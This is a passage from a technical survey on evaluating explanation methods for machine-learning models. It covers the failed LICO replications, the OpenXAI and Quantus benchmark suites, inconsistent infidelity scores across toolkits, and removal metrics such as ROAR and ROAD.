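| Insertion minus deletion | 0.90 | 0 |

Network A scores far better, although the explanations are equally good. It is also less robust, since covering one patch is enough to change its prediction.

Bartak and colleagues put a small red dot in the corner of every image of one class and trained a classifier on the altered dataset. The heatmaps for that class highlighted the dot. The class had a deletion score of 0.026, compared with 0.129 for the whole dataset. Lower is better on this metric, so the heatmaps scored better for the class in which the network had learned to ignore the object.

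This small experiment covers one class and reports only the deletion score, and it does not show that LICO makes networks fragile. But it supports the main point, that a network can get a good deletion score even when it relies on a spurious feature. The heatmap was correct, since the network did rely on the dot, but the score does not measure the network's quality.

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "interpretable". If it means "easy to understand", one could reasonably call the red-dot network very interpretable. Bartak and colleagues use it to mean that the reasons for the network's output match what people expect, and they read the LICO paper's claim the same way.

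The argument also weakens the replications, because if insertion and deletion scores cannot show that LICO improves a network's interpretability, they cannot show that it reduces it. On ImageNet, for example, Fletcher and colleagues found that LICO lowered Grad-CAM's insertion score from 32.6 to 24.7 and its deletion score from 5.3 to 4.4. Both scores are averages of the class probability, so both would fall if the network had simply become less confident. The replications' scores still matter because they failed to reproduce the published improvement.

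Both teams also measured whether heatmaps fell on the object in the picture. Bartak and colleagues found that the share of heat inside the object's outline was lower with LICO (0.396) than with ordinary training (0.459). On another dataset, Fletcher and colleagues found that the overlap between the heatmap and the outline was also lower with LICO (0.141, compared with 0.185). Comparing heatmaps with outlines is more relevant here than in most tests of explanations, because LICO is supposed to make the network focus on the object. If Grad-CAM describes these networks accurately, the results are fairly good evidence against that claim.

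Two further measures from Bartak and colleagues add less. One checks whether the heatmap covers every object when a picture contains several of the same class. It compares each object's share of the heat with its share of the total area:

$$\sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{h_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the area share of object $i$ and $h_i$ is its heat share. For two dogs of equal size, the result is 0 if they receive equal heat and 0.51 if one receives 90% of it. With LICO, the average worsened from 0.216 to 0.253, but the runs varied by about 0.02. The other measure is whether the heatmap moves with the image when someone shifts or crops it. LICO did slightly better than ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on the 50 ImageNet classes.

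### Missing code and missing replies

The LICO repository contained no code until January 2024, several months after the paper came out. Code appeared after Fletcher and colleagues emailed the authors to say it was missing, but it did not include a training loop. Fletcher and colleagues describe the manifold-matching penalty as missing too, but Bartak and colleagues found a partial version of it.

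Fletcher and colleagues wrote to the authors for more than four weeks and got no answer to their questions. Bartak and colleagues tried email and GitHub and did not hear back during their study. Without a reply, nobody outside the original team can tell whether an undocumented step explains the difference. Fletcher and colleagues conclude only that the results cannot be reproduced from the paper and the public code as they stand.

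This fits the implementation view, especially when compared with the label-free study, where the code worked, replies came quickly, and correlations matched to within 0.02. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two papers make different kinds of claims and a method that does not work would also be hard to reproduce.

### Differences between the paper and the code

The LICO code conflicts with the paper in at least three places. The paper's similarity formula uses negative distances, so closer images count as more similar, but Bartak and colleagues found that the code leaves out the minus sign. For an image at distances 0, 1 and 2 from itself and two others, with $\tau = 1$, the paper's formula gives similarities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The code gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the farthest image counts as the most similar.

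The other two conflicts concern the text prompt. The paper describes matching feature maps to separate pieces of the prompt, but Fletcher and colleagues found that the code reduces each prompt to a single list of numbers. They believe this makes the optimal-transport penalty meaningless, since every feature map then has the same target. In the paper, all classes also share the same context tokens, while the code learns separate tokens for each class.

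The separate tokens may be the better design. Bartak and colleagues noticed that CLIP processes a prompt from left to right, so shared tokens placed before the class name produce the same output for every class and cannot carry information about any of them. When they tried separate tokens as their own improvement, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 81.9%, and the share of the heat inside the object rose from 0.396 to 0.418. The code may therefore be closer than the paper to whatever produced the published results. Separate tokens still did worse than ordinary training, which reached 82.2% and 0.459.

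The paper also leaves out details needed to replicate it. It doesn't give the size of the network for CIFAR-10 and refers readers to other papers' settings instead. It also doesn't specify whether to rescale the image and text features before computing the penalties, and Bartak and colleagues found that training was unstable without rescaling.

The learned number $\tau$ may also be a problem. If it grows very large, every similarity approaches $1/B$, and the manifold-matching penalty vanishes without the network having learned anything from the text. Bartak and colleagues limited its range to prevent this. On CIFAR-10, Fletcher and colleagues got 93.5% accuracy with a learned $\tau$ and 93.4% with a fixed one, so this flaw probably does not explain the failure.

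The two teams filled the gaps differently and reached the same conclusion, so a coding error by one of them is an unlikely explanation. Both could still have missed the same undocumented step. Neither team ran the full ImageNet experiment, which is the original paper's main evidence for better heatmaps. Bartak and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), while the original study used 200 on CIFAR-100.

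### Retrained models and rewritten metrics

All four teams trained their own networks. Retraining is the right test for a training method such as LICO, because its claimed benefits should hold on average for newly trained networks. An explainer can instead be tested on the original network, which would have shown whether the retrained weights caused the difference in the CIFAR-10 curves.

Both LICO teams also needed new code for the metrics. Fletcher and colleagues wrote their own insertion and deletion tests, and Bartak and colleagues took theirs from the repository of a competing method. The LICO paper would have been little help, because it describes deletion as copying pixels from the original image into a blurred one, which is how insertion works. It also seems to have swapped two scores in its main table. For RISE with ordinary training, it lists an insertion score of 54.0 and a deletion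 score of 11.7. The difference is 42.3, but the table gives 43.6 for RISE and 42.3 for a neighbouring explainer.

Differences in metric code make it risky to compare one team's scores with another's. They matter less when comparing ordinary training with LICO, because each team used the same code for both. The replication reports also contain inconsistencies. For example, Fletcher and colleagues name one network for their ImageNet experiment in the text and a larger one in a table caption.

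### Results that hold on one dataset

Some claims hold only for a particular combination of dataset and explanation method. Fletcher and colleagues found that LICO raised the Grad-CAM score on CIFAR-10 from 25.8 to 28.2, and in a separate experiment from 25.8 to 30.1. A team that tested only this combination would have reported a successful replication. But the score for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell from 9.9 to 1.7 on the same dataset, and the Grad-CAM score fell on the other three datasets they tried.

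## How benchmark suites are built and why one metric scores differently across toolkits

Researchers build benchmark suites so that each team does not have to find or write its own metric code, as both LICO replications had to. A suite fixes the data, the trained models and the metric code, so only the explainer varies.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena et al., 2022) describes a benchmark suite for tabular data with what the team calls the first public leaderboards for explainers. Its stages are typical of benchmark suites, and the team documents its settings well enough for readers to see where it made choices.

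### Data and trained models

OpenXAI began with five real tabular datasets and one synthetic one. The real datasets are German Credit, COMPAS, Adult Income (the census extract that Patel used), HELOC (applications for home-equity credit) and Give Me Some Credit (for predicting financial distress). Agarwal and colleagues later added two medical datasets. For the synthetic dataset, they wrote a generator that records which features determine each label, so explanations can be compared with a known answer.

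Datasets with the same name can differ in size. An early version of the paper lists 18,876 rows for COMPAS and 48,842 for Adult Income, while a later version lists 6,172 and 45,222. Krishna and colleagues used 4,937 COMPAS defendants. The default share of rows held back for testing also fell from 30% to 20%. Matching a published score therefore requires the version of the suite that produced it.

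The team trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units on each dataset, and published the weights of both so that others can explain exactly the same models. Both models are about 94% accurate on Give Me Some Credit, but on German Credit the logistic regression reaches 64.0% and the network 61.5%. A ranking of explainers on models with such low accuracy may not hold for more accurate ones.

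### Explainers behind one interface

OpenXAI offers LIME, SHAP, plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, plus a control that assigns random numbers. The user names an explainer, passes in the model and inputs, and gets attributions back. To add an explainer, a researcher writes one function that takes a model and inputs and returns attributions.

This is convenient, but it hides settings that affect the attributions. For example, LIME runs with Gaussian noise around the input and without its library's default binning, which makes it close to C-LIME.

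OpenXAI runs Integrated Gradients with the `multiply_by_inputs` option switched off, which drops the factor $x_i - x'_i$ from the formula and leaves the average gradient along the path. For the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 6) with a zero baseline, the standard formula gives (3, 6) and OpenXAI's setting gives (3, 1). With OpenXAI's setting, the attributions no longer sum to the change in output, and the order of the two features reverses. A reader who runs the standard formula could therefore get a different ranking from the leaderboard's even if neither program has a bug.

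### Twenty-two metrics or eleven

The first version of OpenXAI reported 22 metrics and later versions report eleven, mostly because the metrics are counted differently. The eleven consist of eight faithfulness metrics and three stability metrics. Six of the faithfulness metrics are the agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues, used here to compare an explanation with a known answer instead of with another explanation. The other two are prediction gaps. The stability metrics compare the change in an explanation with the change in the input, the network's internal values or its output.

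The first version then counted each of the eleven metrics again as a fairness metric, since one can compare its average across two groups, such as men and women. The later version still describes this comparison but no longer counts it as an additional metric. The comparison is useful, but it shows no disparity when an explainer is equally bad for both groups. In the early results, gradient times input showed the least disparity between groups, although it did poorly on faithfulness and stability.

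For the real tabular datasets, the known answer is the list of the logistic regression's coefficients. This choice largely determines in advance which methods score well. With OpenXAI's setting, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad all return a linear model's weights. Gradient times input and SHAP score lower because they compute a different quantity, even though they compute it correctly.

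### The two prediction gaps

Most models have no coefficients to compare with, so the suite also needs a metric that works without a known answer. Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI) adds a little noise to the $K$ features with the highest attributions and measures how far the predicted probability moves on average:

$$\mathrm{PGI}(x, K) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\big]$$

Here $x'$ is a copy of $x$ with noise added only to the top $K$ features. Prediction Gap on Unimportant features (PGU) has the same formula, but with noise added only to the other features. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

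We can use the output of the linear model above as the score and alter an input by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average size of this noise is about 0.08, so altering $x_1$ moves the output by 0.24 on average, and altering $x_2$ moves it by 0.08.

| Explanation | Top feature | PGI with $K = 1$ | PGU with $K = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (3, 1) | $x_1$ | 0.24 | 0.08 |
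| Integrated Gradients, standard formula (3, 6) | $x_2$ | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The gradient scores better because adding small noise tests the model's slopes, as in the noise test of Han and colleagues. Neither gap measures the effect of setting the features to zero. Both depend only on which features rank highest, so the attributions (3, 1) and (300, 1) get the same score.

The amount of noise also affects the score. For the published faithfulness results, Agarwal and colleagues used 100 noisy copies with a standard deviation of 0.1. Binary features flip with a probability of about 0.08, which gives the same average change. But the same appendix lists 0.05 as the default for the suite's noise generator. On a linear score, halving the noise halves the gap, so a user who kept that default could get scores half as large as the published ones.

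### From single scores to a leaderboard

The suite calculates each metric for every test input and averages the results. For metrics that need a $K$, the early version covered all values of $K$ and took the area under the resulting curve. The best feature agreement in its tables is 0.957 (22/23) on HELOC, which has 23 features, and 0.923 (12/13) on Adult Income, which has 13. With $d$ features, the curve runs from $K = 1$ to $K = d$, a width of $d - 1$, but the code apparently divided the area by $d$. A perfect explanation therefore scored less than 1, by an amount that depended on the dataset.

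In the later version, a perfect explanation scores 1.000, but random attributions score 0.155 on the synthetic data, which has 20 features. Random attributions should score about 0.5 when averaged over all values of $K$. The lower score is consistent with averaging only over the top quarter of the features ($K = 1$ to $5$), which gives an expected score of 0.15. Feature agreement scores from the two versions are therefore on different scales.

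OpenXAI has one leaderboard per dataset, which visitors can sort by any metric. To enter an explainer, a researcher submits the code with the average and standard error of each metric, and the OpenXAI team checks the results before listing them. This check is an advantage over a table in a paper, but it does not catch everything. A snapshot of the German Credit leaderboard lists numbers under one stability metric that the OpenXAI paper's table lists under another.

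### A ranking that depended on signs

From the early results, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad was the most faithful explainer on average, with a 30.7% advantage on PGU. They also found that LIME was best at getting signs right, with a 61.6% advantage on sign agreement. The table compares early results for one dataset with later results for another, both using a logistic regression model.

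| Explainer | HELOC (early): feature agreement | Sign agreement | PGU | PGI | Framingham heart study (later): feature agreement | Sign agreement | PGU | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.498 | 0.251 | 0.123 | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.025 |
| Plain gradient | 0.957 | 0.469 | 0.129 | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.074 | 0.042 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.957 | 0.469 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.074 | 0.042 |
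| SmoothGrad | 0.957 | 0.274 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.074 | 0.042 |
| LIME | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.156 | 0.104 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.074 | 0.042 |
| Gradient times input | 0.582 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.089 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.586 | 0.269 | 0.121 | 0.136 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.089 | 0.029 |

The early HELOC numbers are hard to reconcile. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all have the highest possible feature agreement, so their top features were the same at every $K$. PGI and PGU should then have altered the same features and given the three explainers the same scores. Yet SmoothGrad's PGU is less than half that of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which do no better than random attributions.

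The likely cause is how the code handles signs. If it ranked features by signed value when computing the two gaps, it would have treated features with large negative attributions as unimportant. This would not have affected SmoothGrad if its attributions were all positive, as its low sign agreement suggests.

LIME's advantage on signs probably has a similar origin. In a two-class logistic regression, the gradient of the predicted class's probability has the same signs as the coefficients when the model predicts one class, and the opposite signs when it predicts the other. An explainer that always explained the same class would avoid this reversal. The two classes are about equally common in HELOC, so sign agreement would be 0.957 for roughly half the applicants and zero for the rest, giving an average close to the 0.469 in the table.

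This diagnosis is an inference from the published numbers, but it is consistent with the later version, whose settings include a switch for absolute values that is turned off. In that version, the three gradient explainers have perfect sign agreement on both medical datasets and tie with LIME on PGI and PGU. Both early findings have disappeared, at least for logistic regression.

The random control was the best sign that something was wrong. On Adult Income, the plain gradient scored worse on PGU than random attributions did (0.391 against 0.282), although it ordered the features exactly as the model's coefficients do. Outsiders can find such an error more easily in a shared suite because the settings and the control are public, but until someone does, the error affects the scores of every explainer on the leaderboard.

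### Libraries and later suites

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) presents a library of metrics without fixed tasks. The user supplies a model, inputs, labels and attributions, and the library returns scores. By the team's count, it had 27 metrics, compared with two each in Captum and AIX360 and one in TorchRay. Nine measure faithfulness, six localisation (whether a heatmap falls on the object), four robustness to small changes in the input, three complexity, three adherence to axioms, and two the effect of randomising the model or labels.

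Quantus lets users replace parts of a metric, including the baseline value that stands in for a missing pixel, because metrics need adapting to the data and to the people who will use the explanations. Two users of the same Quantus metric may therefore have run different tests. In a demonstration on ImageNet, Hedström and colleagues varied only how a faithfulness test replaces pixels, to see how this affected the ranking of the explainers. Quantus works on nearly any model, but its users must make sure their scores are comparable, whereas OpenXAI's fixed tasks give comparable scores for a few tabular datasets.

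Some recent benchmarks build their own tasks on top of Quantus. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses five Quantus metrics to evaluate LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (occlusion for tables) on 32 datasets. It reports that explanation quality does not always follow the model's accuracy and seems to depend more on the dataset's complexity and feature distribution.

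One of the five metrics, Selectivity, removes features in order of importance and records how the prediction falls. Quantus offers it only for images, so the team reshaped each table row into an image whose pixels were the features. The metric runs on these images, but the team had split each categorical feature into several columns, so removing one pixel can produce a row that describes a person with no occupation. The paper's data summary also seems to omit a dataset, since the average number of classes it gives, 2.419, is possible for 31 datasets but not for 32.

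*ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) puts SHAP, LIME and DiCE behind one interface and uses COMPAS, Adult Income and a set of LendingClub loans as data. DiCE returns counterfactuals, altered inputs that would have received a different prediction, such as a loan application with a higher income. Metrics designed for attributions do not apply directly to counterfactuals. ExplainBench instead measures how well an explanation approximates the model, how many features it involves and how stable it is. Afful argues that the field lacks a standard framework for comparing explanations, but he mentions neither OpenXAI nor Quantus in his review of earlier work. If developers build each new suite from scratch, they will keep adding incompatible versions of the same metric.

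Other suites have narrower purposes. XAI-Bench and XAI-Units use data or models for which the right explanation is known, and LATEC compares a large set of metrics.

Explaining language models requires a wider interface than any of these. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes two frameworks for evaluating highlights, which are explanations that mark the important parts of a text. The simplest highlight gives each token (a word or part of a word) one score, like any attribution. But when a model checks a claim about someone named Rodney against a passage of evidence, the important feature may be that the name occurs in both, so Sun also covers scores for pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. A text of 100 tokens has 10,000 ordered pairs, and a suite that expects one number per feature cannot represent their scores. The second framework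 evaluates highlights meant to show how a model used the context it received.

### Over 400 metrics in 41 groups

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) searched the literature for metrics that need no human judges. They found 362 publications that proposed new metrics or variants of old ones, with more than 400 metrics in total. Many of these differed only in settings or small details. The team sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work.

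The median group has five publications, but the group that compares explanations with a known answer has 119, and the group that alters the features an explanation points to, as PGI does, has 75. Eight groups have only one publication. Of the 41 groups, 18 mainly measure faithfulness and three more do so partly. Twelve measure whether an explanation looks plausible to people. Only two measure whether an explainer gives the same result when rerun, even though this is often in doubt.

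Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score, so researchers can usually say only that one explainer scored better than another. This encourages them to compare their scores with those in other papers, which is valid only if the software used in each paper computes the metric the same way.

### One metric in four programs

Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, tested this. They found 17 toolkits with 86 evaluation metrics between them, and sometimes the same metric had different names. Quantus's "Avg-Sensitivity", for example, is "Sensitivity" in Captum. They then chose infidelity, the metric with the most implementations. Yeh and colleagues introduced it in 2019 with this definition:

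$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is a random change to the input. The product $I \cdot \phi$ is the drop in output predicted from the attribution, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

Le and colleagues used Quantus to produce three explanations for one handwritten MNIST digit, using the classifier from the original infidelity paper. They scored the explanations with the original infidelity code and three toolkits, all at default settings. They did not use a fourth toolkit, XAI-Bench, which would have needed substantial adaptation. The last column is calculated from their results.

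| Program | Integrated Gradients | Gradient Shap | Saliency (plain gradient) | Saliency relative to Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 times |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 times |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 times |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 times |

The order of the explainers is the same in every row, but the scores for the same explanation differ by factors of up to about 500,000. The relative gaps between explainers also differ. In Captum, Gradient Shap scores much closer to saliency than to Integrated Gradients, and in the other three programs it is the other way round.

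### Why the scores differ

Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the default perturbation functions, which generate the changes $I$. A linear model shows how strong this effect can be. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x$, so that the actual drop in output is $I \cdot w$. If the changes to the features are independent of each other, with a mean of zero and variance $s^2$, the cross terms vanish and

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I \cdot (\phi - w)\big)^2\Big] = s^2 \sum_i (\phi_i - w_i)^2$$

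For the model $3x_1 + x_2$, the explanation (3, 6) is off by 5 on the second feature, so its infidelity at perturbation scale $s$ is $25 s^2$. This is 0.25 with $s = 0.1$ and 2,500 with $s = 10$. A default perturbation 100 times larger therefore multiplies the score by 10,000 for the same model and explanation.

However, the size of the perturbation cannot fully explain the difference in scores. In this formula, $s^2$ multiplies every explainer's score equally, so if only the size differed, the ratios in the last column would all be the same. Scaling the original code's scores to match those from Quantus would instead require a perturbation about 143 times larger for Integrated Gradients and 731 times larger for saliency.

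The type of perturbation can also differ, and this can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose explanation A is (5, −1) and explanation B is (4, 2), with errors of (2, −2) and (1, 1). If the two features change independently, A scores $8s^2$ and B scores $2s^2$. If the perturbation always changes both features by the same amount, A scores 0 because its errors cancel, and B scores $4s^2$ because its errors add up.

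Something similar may have happened to saliency. A saliency map has no negative values, so its errors often have the same sign and add up when a perturbation darkens a whole patch of the image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every pixel had the same error, changing all the pixels together would give an infidelity 784 times higher than changing them independently. This could explain the factor of 216 in Quantus, but it is a guess because Le and colleagues do not list the default perturbations.

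Processing the attributions before scoring also affects the result, because infidelity compares them with real changes in output. The gradient (3, 1) is exactly right for the linear model, so its infidelity is zero. Dividing it by its maximum gives (1, ⅓), which scores about $4.4 s^2$. PGI would not change, since the order of the features is the same. A toolkit that rescales heatmaps by default would therefore give correct explanations a worse infidelity score without changing their PGI.

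### What one image can and cannot show

One image is enough to show that infidelity scores from different toolkits are not interchangeable. If the toolkits computed the same quantity, these scores would be close for any digit the team picked.

This result is much weaker evidence that rankings survive a change of toolkit, though Le and colleagues partly treat it as such evidence when they say comparisons within a toolkit are still valuable. Saliency was easy to rank because it looked far noisier than Integrated Gradients and Gradient Shap. Those two are harder to compare. If chance alone decided their order, all three toolkits would match the original code one time in eight. Their scores in Quantus differ by only 3%, and infidelity is an average over random perturbations, so another seed might have reversed the order. The paper reports no repeated runs. The example with explanations A and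 B also shows that the definition doesn't guarantee a stable order.

The test also does not separate faulty code from different settings. Doing so would require running all four programs with the same perturbations, much as Koenen and Wright matched settings when comparing explainers. Any remaining difference would come from a bug or a disagreement about the metric's definition. The results support the view that published scores differ because of implementation, but without this comparison they do not show how much of the difference users could remove by specifying a few settings.

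### Reporting a metric

The developers of Quantus warn in its *User guidelines* that the original authors have not verified the library's metrics, which are likely to differ from the originals. They explain that authors often do not publish their code, and that some papers leave out the metric's mathematical definition or its settings. Toolkit developers then have to guess, as the LICO replicators did.

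The guidelines also list the settings that usually affect results most: the perturbation function, the normalisation of the attributions and whether to keep their signs. The linear example suggests the same three. The guidelines advise users to score a random explanation as a control, to check that the metric behaves sensibly on their own model and data.

Le and colleagues draw similar rules for anyone who reports a metric:

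- Give the toolkit, its version and the settings along with the metric's name.
- Do not compare values from different toolkits.
- Use several metrics, since each covers only one aspect of quality.

They also ask toolkit developers to state the input format and the original paper's recommended settings, and to check their code against the original implementation and other toolkits. A full entry might read "infidelity, Captum 0.5.0, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, 1,000 samples, signed attributions without rescaling, seed 0".

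By these rules, the paper reports its own experiment mostly well. It lists the versions of all three toolkits, so a reader can look up the default perturbations it leaves out. But it does not give the index of the MNIST digit it used, so a second team would have to find the digit by eye before trying to reproduce the reported value of 24,780.

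## Whether metrics of faithfulness agree with one another

Even if every toolkit computed infidelity the same way, a researcher would still have to choose between it and dozens of other faithfulness metrics. Most of them remove part of the input and measure how the model's score changes. They differ in what they remove, what they replace it with and which change in the score indicates a faithful explanation.

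### Removal metrics

Both LICO replications used insertion and deletion, which are removal metrics. Pixel flipping works much like deletion. A faithful heatmap should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

Two metrics that DeYoung and others proposed in 2020 for text need only a set $R$ of selected words. Comprehensiveness removes the set, and sufficiency removes everything else:

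$$\mathrm{COMP} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{without } R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{only } R})$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the class it predicted. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score depended on the selected words. A low sufficiency value is good because it means the selected words were nearly enough on their own to produce the score.

These two metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. One example is a model with the score $0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), where the score is 1. Removing a feature means setting it to zero.

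| Selected features | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $x_2$ | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If an explanation can select only one feature, $x_1$ scores better on sufficiency and $x_2$ scores better on comprehensiveness. If it can select two, the metrics again rank the last two rows differently. The product causes the conflict, because $x_2$ adds nothing without $x_3$, but removing $x_2$ from the full input lowers the output substantially.

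Insertion and deletion can conflict for the same reason. Suppose explanation A ranks the features $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and explanation B ranks them $x_2, x_1, x_3$. Averaged over the four stages from the full input to the empty one, the deletion score is 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B, so B is better because lower deletion scores are better. The insertion score is 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B, so A is better on this metric, where higher scores are better.

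Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) note in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that explainers that seem to do well when the most important pixels are removed first may do poorly when the least important are removed first. Part of the reason may be that removing the least important pixels first produces the same inputs as insertion, provided the fill is the same.

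The fill value can also change which explanation scores best. If removing $x_2$ or $x_3$ set it to 1 instead of 0, removing $x_2$ would not lower the model's output, and $x_1$ would be the better choice by comprehensiveness too. A team that wanted its own explainer to rank first could try several metrics and fill values and report the combination that favors it most.

### Retraining on altered images

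In a removal test, the score may fall simply because the altered image is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there.

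Their remedy is remove and retrain, or ROAR. They apply an explainer to every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the modified images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the explainer was at finding informative pixels. They added two controls that do not use the network, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges.

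The team ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, training five networks for each setting. On all three collections and at every level, removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. Averaging noisy maps with SmoothGrad did not help. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean, did far better than both controls.

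The paper that introduced SmoothGrad does not include SmoothGrad-Squared, but according to Hooker and colleagues, the paper's public code uses it by default. A team that ran the code and a team that followed the paper could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about "SmoothGrad".

The poor results of the three simple explainers also seem to depend on the signs of the attributions. When the team squared each map before ranking the pixels, all three did slightly better than random. Squaring removes the signs but keeps the order of the absolute values, so the original rankings had probably put pixels with large negative attributions near the bottom. The early OpenXAI leaderboards appear to have had a similar problem.

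### What ROAR measures

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not of the network being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore objects that the result indicates how well an explainer finds the dataset's key features more than how well it explains the original model. Suppose two features always agree and a model uses only the first. A correct explanation names the first, but once that feature is removed, a retrained model will switch to the second and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test the removal of several different fractions of the pixels, partly so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal redundant features.

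To defend retraining, they used an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which are related to the label. They tested the worst ranking, which puts the 12 unrelated features first. Removing these features without retraining quickly lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

This result is not clearly a success for ROAR. All 16 features share a source of noise, so a linear model can use the 12 that are unrelated to the label to subtract the noise from the other four. If the original model did this, it depended on those 12 features, and the early fall in accuracy reflected that dependence. ROAR correctly shows that the 12 features are unrelated to the label, but faithfulness concerns which features the model uses.

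ROAR also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight explainers at five levels with three repetitions, which takes 120 rounds of training. This was more computation than the researchers could run on ImageNet, so they used the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

### Information in the shape of the gap

Rong and colleagues found another problem with retraining. The pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. Suppose an image belongs to one class if an object is on the left and to another if it is on the right. A good explainer selects the object. Once the object is blacked out, a new network can learn to infer the class from the position of the black patch. Accuracy stays high, so the explainer scores poorly even though it selected the right pixels.

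They express this in terms of mutual information $I$, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the altered image:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is what a new network can learn about the class from the altered image, and it largely determines the accuracy. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the metric should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add if the altered image were already known.

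In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits and the mask contains 1. Black pixels make the mask visible, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. A fill that hid the mask completely would make the third term 1 and the total 0.

Rong and colleagues designed their metric, remove and debias (ROAD), to hide the mask by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours with a linear formula and adding a little noise. They found that with this fill they could skip the retraining without significantly changing the results, which reduced computation by up to 99%.

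ROAD also made the two removal orders agree much more closely. Some of their earlier conflict was therefore due to measurement error, although the three-variable example shows that the orders can conflict without it.

### A preference for blurry heatmaps

ROAR and ROAD may both favour blurry heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which Grad-CAM did slightly better than InputIBA, which produces more detailed maps. When the researchers blurred InputIBA's maps, it performed about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in both metrics.

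Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. A higher score after blurring is therefore suspicious, but it may still be right, because blurring averages out noise and a blurred map can be closer to the truth than a speckled one. A reader cannot tell from a ROAR or ROAD score whether an explainer found the right pixels or merely produced smooth maps.

F-Fidelity, a third approach, fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts missing, so that such inputs are no longer unlike its training data. It then scores every explainer on the same fine-tuned model. This takes one short round of training instead of one for each explainer and removal level. Because the missing parts are random, the model also cannot learn to predict the class from the shape of a mask. But part of the objection to ROAR still applies, because the scores describe a fine-tuned model that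 may use different features from the original.

### LATEC: 17 explainers and 20 metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that tests metrics as well as explainers. It first tabulates 18 earlier comparisons on images, which covered between two and 11 explainers each and used at most four metrics. Two of them used no metric. The comparisons reached conflicting conclusions, and Grad-CAM in particular did well in some and badly in others.

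LATEC uses 17 explainers and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability (which the team calls robustness) and three measure how concise a heatmap is. The team ran them on two-dimensional images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as points in space. For each kind of data, the team used three datasets and three types of network. Some explainers do not work on every network, which leaves 7,560 combinations, and the team scored 50 inputs for each. Raw scores have no common scale, so the team compared ranks.

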